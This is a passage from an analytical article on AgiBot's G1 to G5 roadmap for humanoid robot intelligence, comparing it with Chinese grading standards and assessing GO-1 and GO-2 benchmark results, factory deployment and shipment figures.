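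Several scales have a third level, and none is an obvious match. J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads, and T/CIE 298-2025 covers humanoids. AgiBot's G3 refers to end-to-end task learning, which the D2 Max announcement does not mention. Xu and colleagues also describe a scale from Nanjing University and eight other institutions. It starts at zero, and its level 3 stands for human-like cognition and collaboration.

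Wang Feng and Mao Sitong's third level comes closest to the Chinese description because it combines language instructions with several tasks. Their scale appeared in January 2026, so AgiBot could have used it, but there is no evidence that it did. AgiBot may instead have meant the number to remind buyers of self-driving cars.

If "Level 3" has its SAE meaning, a customer's guard could do other work while the D2 Max patrols, but would have to respond whenever it signaled for help. On Wang and Mao's scale, the guard might have to keep watching it in unfamiliar places. To make the claim checkable, AgiBot would need to name the scale, state who has to respond and how quickly, and list the terrain and weather that "all-terrain" covers.

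## How the roadmap was received and what AgiBot built next

The press paid little attention to the G1 to G5 roadmap. TMTPost covers it and the AIDEA data system together in half a sentence, in a report mostly about robots, shipments and investors. McKay is the exception, mentioning the technology roadmap in the headline and briefly describing the levels. KrASIA's *Agibot unveils five humanoid robots commercialization on the horizon*, adapted from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, omits the roadmap but reports that the A2's improved hand can move in 19 independent ways, up from 11. Jiang presents the launch as a challenge to Tesla's Optimus robot.

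This was a reasonable way to cover a product launch, because AgiBot gave shipping dates and targets for the robots but no test for the levels that a reporter could check. AgiBot seems to have had similar priorities. The August 2024 entries in its company timeline, *Create Unlimited Productivity via Intelligent Machines*, and in the milestones on its online shop list the A2 and X1 robots but not the roadmap.

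No Chinese commentary on the five levels has surfaced, though Chinese writers have had more to say about AgiBot's business. *智元,想跟宇樹爭第一* (2026), Dingjiao One's article about AgiBot's rivalry with Unitree, quotes an investor who thought the value placed on humanoids' future uses could fall to zero if they did not become more general and find real demand in 2026. The investor judged generality, which the roadmap was supposed to measure, by whether customers would appear. Analysts cited by Wang in April 2026 warned that rapid expansion would put greater demands on AgiBot's manufacturing and customer management, on top of the technical challenges.

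### A Shanghai standard with the same labels

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's group standard T/SAIAS 016-2024, which uses the same five labels, came out in October 2024, two months after AgiBot's launch. Li reports in *Shanghai takes national lead in humanoid robots* that a government-backed innovation centre for humanoid robots unveiled it with "top industry players", along with a second standard on classifying humanoids. The centre's general manager, Xu Bin, planned a training ground where 100 humanoids would help put the standards into practice.

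The standard appears under two Chinese titles, which almost certainly refer to the same document. Xu and colleagues call it *具身智能 智能化等级分级指南*, a guide to grading levels of intelligence. A review of 2024 by the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality calls it *具身智能智能化发展阶段分级指南*, a guide to grading stages of development. The English versions differ in the same way. Li's uses "stage", while the one in Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) uses "levels".

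Xu and colleagues write that the standard grades core abilities such as perception, cognition, decision-making and autonomy. Their summary groups the five levels into three bands:

| Level | T/SAIAS 016-2024 | AgiBot's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Basic intelligence: follows preset rules or uses simple perception, and handles basic operations in restricted settings | Basic automation |
| G2 | Intermediate intelligence: combines several kinds of sensing, adapts to changes and can keep improving by learning from data | Generalisable atomic skills |
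| G3 | Same band as G2 | End-to-end task learning |
| G4 | General intelligence: makes its own decisions and carries out complex tasks | No definition found |
| G5 | Same band as G4 | Highly generalised, autonomous robots with a wide range of tasks |

The two scales are closest at the bottom and the top. The standard's G1 allows for simple perception, so it includes a factory arm that corrects its aim with a camera, which is a borderline case on AgiBot's scale. In the middle, the standard grades robots by what they can do, while AgiBot's phrases mostly describe how they do it. A robot with a library of skills and one with an end-to-end model could both belong in the standard's middle band. The standard may also be stricter about learning. A robot whose skills never improve could meet AgiBot's description of G2 but would struggle to meet a requirement for continued improvement.

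The shared labels, shared city and two-month gap suggest a link with AgiBot but do not prove one. No list of the standard's drafters has been found, and Li does not name the industry players. AgiBot did work on other standards connected with the same association. Drafting notes from January 2025 list it as a contributor to a standard for coding humanoids' status data, and notes from August 2025 list it and Unitree among the drafters of a standard on how long humanoids run between failures.

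Judging by the dates, either AgiBot or T/SAIAS 016-2024 could have borrowed the labels from the other. The standard on status data went from a first meeting to a draft for public comment in about two months, while the one on failures took about ten months from first draft to that stage. If T/SAIAS 016-2024 was written at the faster pace, work on it could have started after AgiBot's launch and adopted AgiBot's labels. At the slower pace, a draft would have existed well before August, and AgiBot could have taken the labels from it.

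### The national standard and Peng's committee post

China's planned national standard for grading embodied intelligence is titled *人工智能 具身智能智能化分级*. According to Xu and colleagues, the China Electronics Standardization Institute leads the drafting, under the national committee for information technology standards.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* names Peng as one of five deputy chairmen on the 76-member committee. Wang Xingxing of Unitree is another deputy chairman, and Wang He of Galbot is an ordinary member. They are the two rival founders who have proposed their own thresholds. Staff from the institute drafting the national grading standard also have seats. However, a different committee oversees that standard, and there is no evidence that Peng has worked on it or promoted G1 to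 G5 there.

Robot makers are useful on such a committee because they know how their machines fail, but they also have an interest in criteria that their own robots can meet. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, took part in the launch of an AgiBot programme for partners and developers in April 2026, according to datayuan. His involvement shows how closely officials and companies work together in the field, but not that AgiBot has influenced any particular standard.

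Xu and colleagues say that without consensus on grading, buyers have trouble comparing robots from different makers, and companies along the supply chain find it harder to work together. They want a national standard to guide the field, backed by quantitative tests. International work is at an even earlier stage. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026) dates the start of drafting to 17 July 2026. The planned topics include perception, autonomous planning and cooperation between several machines.

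### AgiBot World and GO-1

There is no agreed test for the roadmap, so AgiBot's later models are the best available check on it. AgiBot's announcements do not assign these models to levels, and readers can only infer a match from the short phrases used to describe the levels in 2024.

The AgiBot World data set supplied recordings of whole tasks, the data that level G3 needs most. According to OpenDriveLab, the research group that worked on the data set with AgiBot, more than 100 robots of the same type collected the data. The team would record a small batch, train a model on it and run the model on a robot, then change the collection method to fix whatever had gone wrong.

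To test the data separately from its own model, the team trained two versions of RDT, an open-source robot model, one on AgiBot World and the other on Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of robot data. In familiar conditions, the AgiBot World version had an average completion score of 0.77, against 0.47 for the other. In unfamiliar conditions, the scores were 0.67 and 0.38. An early release of AgiBot World with only 236 hours of recordings did better than Open X-Embodiment, which has about 2,000 hours, and this suggests that careful collection mattered more than volume.

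AgiBot's own model, GO-1, followed in March 2025. It was designed to get around the shortage of robot recordings by learning from ordinary video as well. Video of a person pouring tea shows the movement but contains no commands that a robot could copy, so GO-1 works in three steps:

1. During training, one network compares successive video frames and compresses the change between them into a few symbols, called latent actions. These can describe a movement whether a person or a robot makes it.
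2. A planner, built on a model that already understands images and text, looks at the robot's camera images and the instruction and predicts which latent actions should come next.
3. An "action expert" turns this prediction into motor commands. It starts from random values and refines them repeatedly until they form a smooth movement.

OpenDriveLab tested GO-1 on five tasks, including pouring water and restocking drinks. Each task had 30 trials, 10 in a familiar set-up and 20 with changes or distractions. GO-1 succeeded more than 60% of the time on complex tasks and outperformed RDT by 32%. The planner alone raised the average completion score by 0.12.

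These are useful results from a small test. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 30 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. The lead over RDT is probably too large to be luck, but the gain from the planner is near the limit of what 150 trials per model can detect. OpenDriveLab also reports that performance rose predictably as training data increased, with a correlation of 0.97. That figure appears to come from only three data set sizes, and three points with no underlying trend would line up this well about one time in six.

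GO-1 fits level G3 best, because a single trained system carries out whole chores. The trials with changes and distractions are also evidence of some generalisation, but five tasks are far too few to show the wide range expected at G5. The developers ran the tests themselves, and no independent repeat has surfaced. AGIBOT says a robotics journal accepted the work and a major conference nominated it for a best-paper award. This means outsiders reviewed the research, but reviewers do not normally rerun robot trials.

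### Lessons from opening GO-1

When the team released GO-1 as open source in September 2025, it also described what had gone wrong. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025) attributes much of the trouble to the systems and data around the model. A robot that uses the wrong coordinate system will fail however good the model's predictions are. Even when the team replayed a recorded movement on a robot with everything in the same place, the arm could miss by one to ten millimetres.

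Some successful recordings taught the robot unwanted behavior. In a supermarket scanning task, the recordings began with the robot standing still, and the trained model learned to stay still too. The scene also looked the same after each item, so the model could not tell which items it had already scanned. This second problem shows a weakness in level G3 as AgiBot described it, because a model can learn every movement in a chore and still lose track of which steps it has finished. A separate planner could keep a list of those steps.

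The team improved its data collection by having a second person interfere. While one operator guided the robot, the other moved objects, altered the lighting or changed the instruction halfway through, for example from picking up a kiwi to an orange. The operator had to recover each time, so the recordings contained corrections as well as perfect runs. GO-1 also adapted to robot bodies that were not in its initial training, and learned to fold cloth on them from fewer than 200 demonstrations. This is evidence of few-shot learning, though people had chosen and demonstrated the task.

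The lesson about testing matters most for any scale of levels. OpenDriveLab found that the same model could perform differently in the morning and the afternoon because the light had changed or someone had nudged an object. In its example, 5% noise hides a 2% improvement. Even without that noise, a team would need more than 9,000 trials of each model to reliably detect a rise in success rate from 60% to 62%. OpenDriveLab responded by controlling the lighting and measuring the position of every strawberry and carrot with rulers. This makes it easier to tell which of two models is better, but a robot that always finds the strawberry in the same spot has not shown that it can generalise. A fair test of level G2 would need to vary the positions and use the same variations for every robot.

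### GO-2

AgiBot released GO-2 on 9 April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* (2026). The company acknowledged that the main fault of the earlier model, GO-1, was that it could make a sensible plan and then fail to follow it. Errors built up over long tasks because the part that controlled movement often did not follow the model's reasoning.

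In GO-2, a slower module first plans a rough sequence of movements. A faster module follows the plan and makes small corrections based on what the robot senses. AGIBOT trained the faster module to cope with plans that were only roughly right, since a real planner will make mistakes.

AGIBOT published four main results:

| Test | What it involves | GO-2's result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Simulated tasks with varied layouts, objects, goals and lengths | 98.5% average success |
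| LIBERO-Plus | A version of LIBERO with added disturbances | 86.6% zero-shot success |
| VLABench | Generalisation to new categories of object and new textures | Average score of 47.4 |
| Genie Sim 3.0 | Training only in AgiBot's simulator, then testing on real robots | 82.9% success |

GO-2 failed about nine times as often on LIBERO-Plus as on LIBERO (13.4% against 1.5%). That is still a good result under disturbance, and it is better evidence for the "generalizable" skills of level G2 than anything AgiBot published in 2024. The VLABench score shows how much harder new kinds of object can be. GO-2 also fits level G3 because it is a trained system that covers both planning and movement. None of the four tests comes close to the open-ended range of level G5.

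All four figures come from AGIBOT, as does the claim to have beaten leading models such as Nvidia's GR00T. LIBERO and VLABench are public benchmarks, so anyone with access to GO-2 could check those scores. The real-robot result is harder to judge because AGIBOT does not give the tasks or the number of trials. AGIBOT also says that two leading AI conferences accepted research behind GO-2, but acceptance again supports the methods more than the scores.

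### From levels to deployment

Eight days after the GO-2 release, Deng Taihua presented a productivity timetable that AgiBot calls the "XYZ curve". In the X period, robots learn to move well and companies learn to mass-produce them. AgiBot's English announcement dates this period to 2022–2026, while datayuan's Chinese account ends it in 2025. Deployment grows in the Y period, which runs until 2030. In the Z period, robots come into widespread use and groups of them start to show collective intelligence.

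AgiBot also expects generalisation to expand significantly in the Z period. If level G5 fits anywhere on this curve, it is probably there, though AgiBot has not linked the two. The roadmap mentioned generalisation as early as level G2. The new timetable allows for several years of profitable work by robots with more limited abilities.

Deng's commercial targets for AgiBot itself are 10,000 robots at work in its first deployment settings and annual revenue above ten billion yuan by its fifth year. The company declared 2026 "Deployment Year One", and Peng told the same conference that the industry was moving from selling robots to delivering results. According to AGIBOT, Peng said in July that people should stop judging robots by a single impressive demonstration and ask whether companies can build, deliver and integrate them reliably.

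The change is smaller than the slogans suggest, since commercial use was already AgiBot's theme at the 2024 launch. The loss of the technical levels is more noticeable. AgiBot's main announcements from April and July 2026 do not use G1 to G5, and the "Level 3" it gave its D2 Max quadruped has no stated connection with them. The company still measures its progress towards general ability in private. TMTPost's *The 'deployment era inaugural year' of embodied intelligence has arrived* (2026) reports an internal estimate that AgiBot was 30% of the way to an embodied equivalent of GPT-3, the 2020 language model. AgiBot may still use the five levels internally, but no public use of them since the launch has surfaced.

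A tablet factory in Nanchang shows what Peng's new criterion can measure. AgiBot reports that its G2 robots there handle about 3,000 tablets a shift on a quality-inspection line, with less than 4% of time lost to stoppages. In Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), Yao Maoqing says the first workstation took about four months to go live and later copies took one to two weeks. These figures come from the company and describe one well-defined job. The faster copies show that AgiBot can repeat that job elsewhere, which is easier than learning a different one. AgiBot also says the robots respond to changes in object position, which offers some support for level G2 of the roadmap but little for anything higher.

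### Why shipments do not show generality

AgiBot built its 10,000th robot by March 2026 and its 15,000th in June, and it now reports its 20,000th on its online shop. It expects to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026. These numbers show that AgiBot can manufacture at scale and find buyers, but making more robots does not make them more versatile.

Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, attributed the growth largely to new suppliers that knew how to manufacture in volume, many of them from the car industry. Production took more than two years to reach 5,000 robots, then only six more months to reach 15,000. Better suppliers can increase output without any change to the robots' intelligence.

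The totals also combine different kinds of machines. The Shanghai Municipal Government describes the first 15,000 as humanoids, but AgiBot calls them only robots, and its range includes four-legged machines and commercial cleaners. One customer, Chimelong Spaceship Park, has more than 300 AgiBot robots for work such as entertainment and visitor services. Robots that do one narrow job well, such as cleaning or performing on stage, can sell in large numbers. Zhan said the main obstacle to wider use was finding enough settings where robots make commercial sense. Price and safety may be part of the reason, but a robot that could learn almost any job would be useful in far more settings.

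The data a large fleet records could still make future robots more general, but the benefit depends on how varied the work is. OpenDriveLab found that even a 30-second recording of a robot picking something up contains hundreds of nearly identical frames that add very little to a model's training. A thousand robots loading the same tablets would produce similar repetition on a much larger scale.
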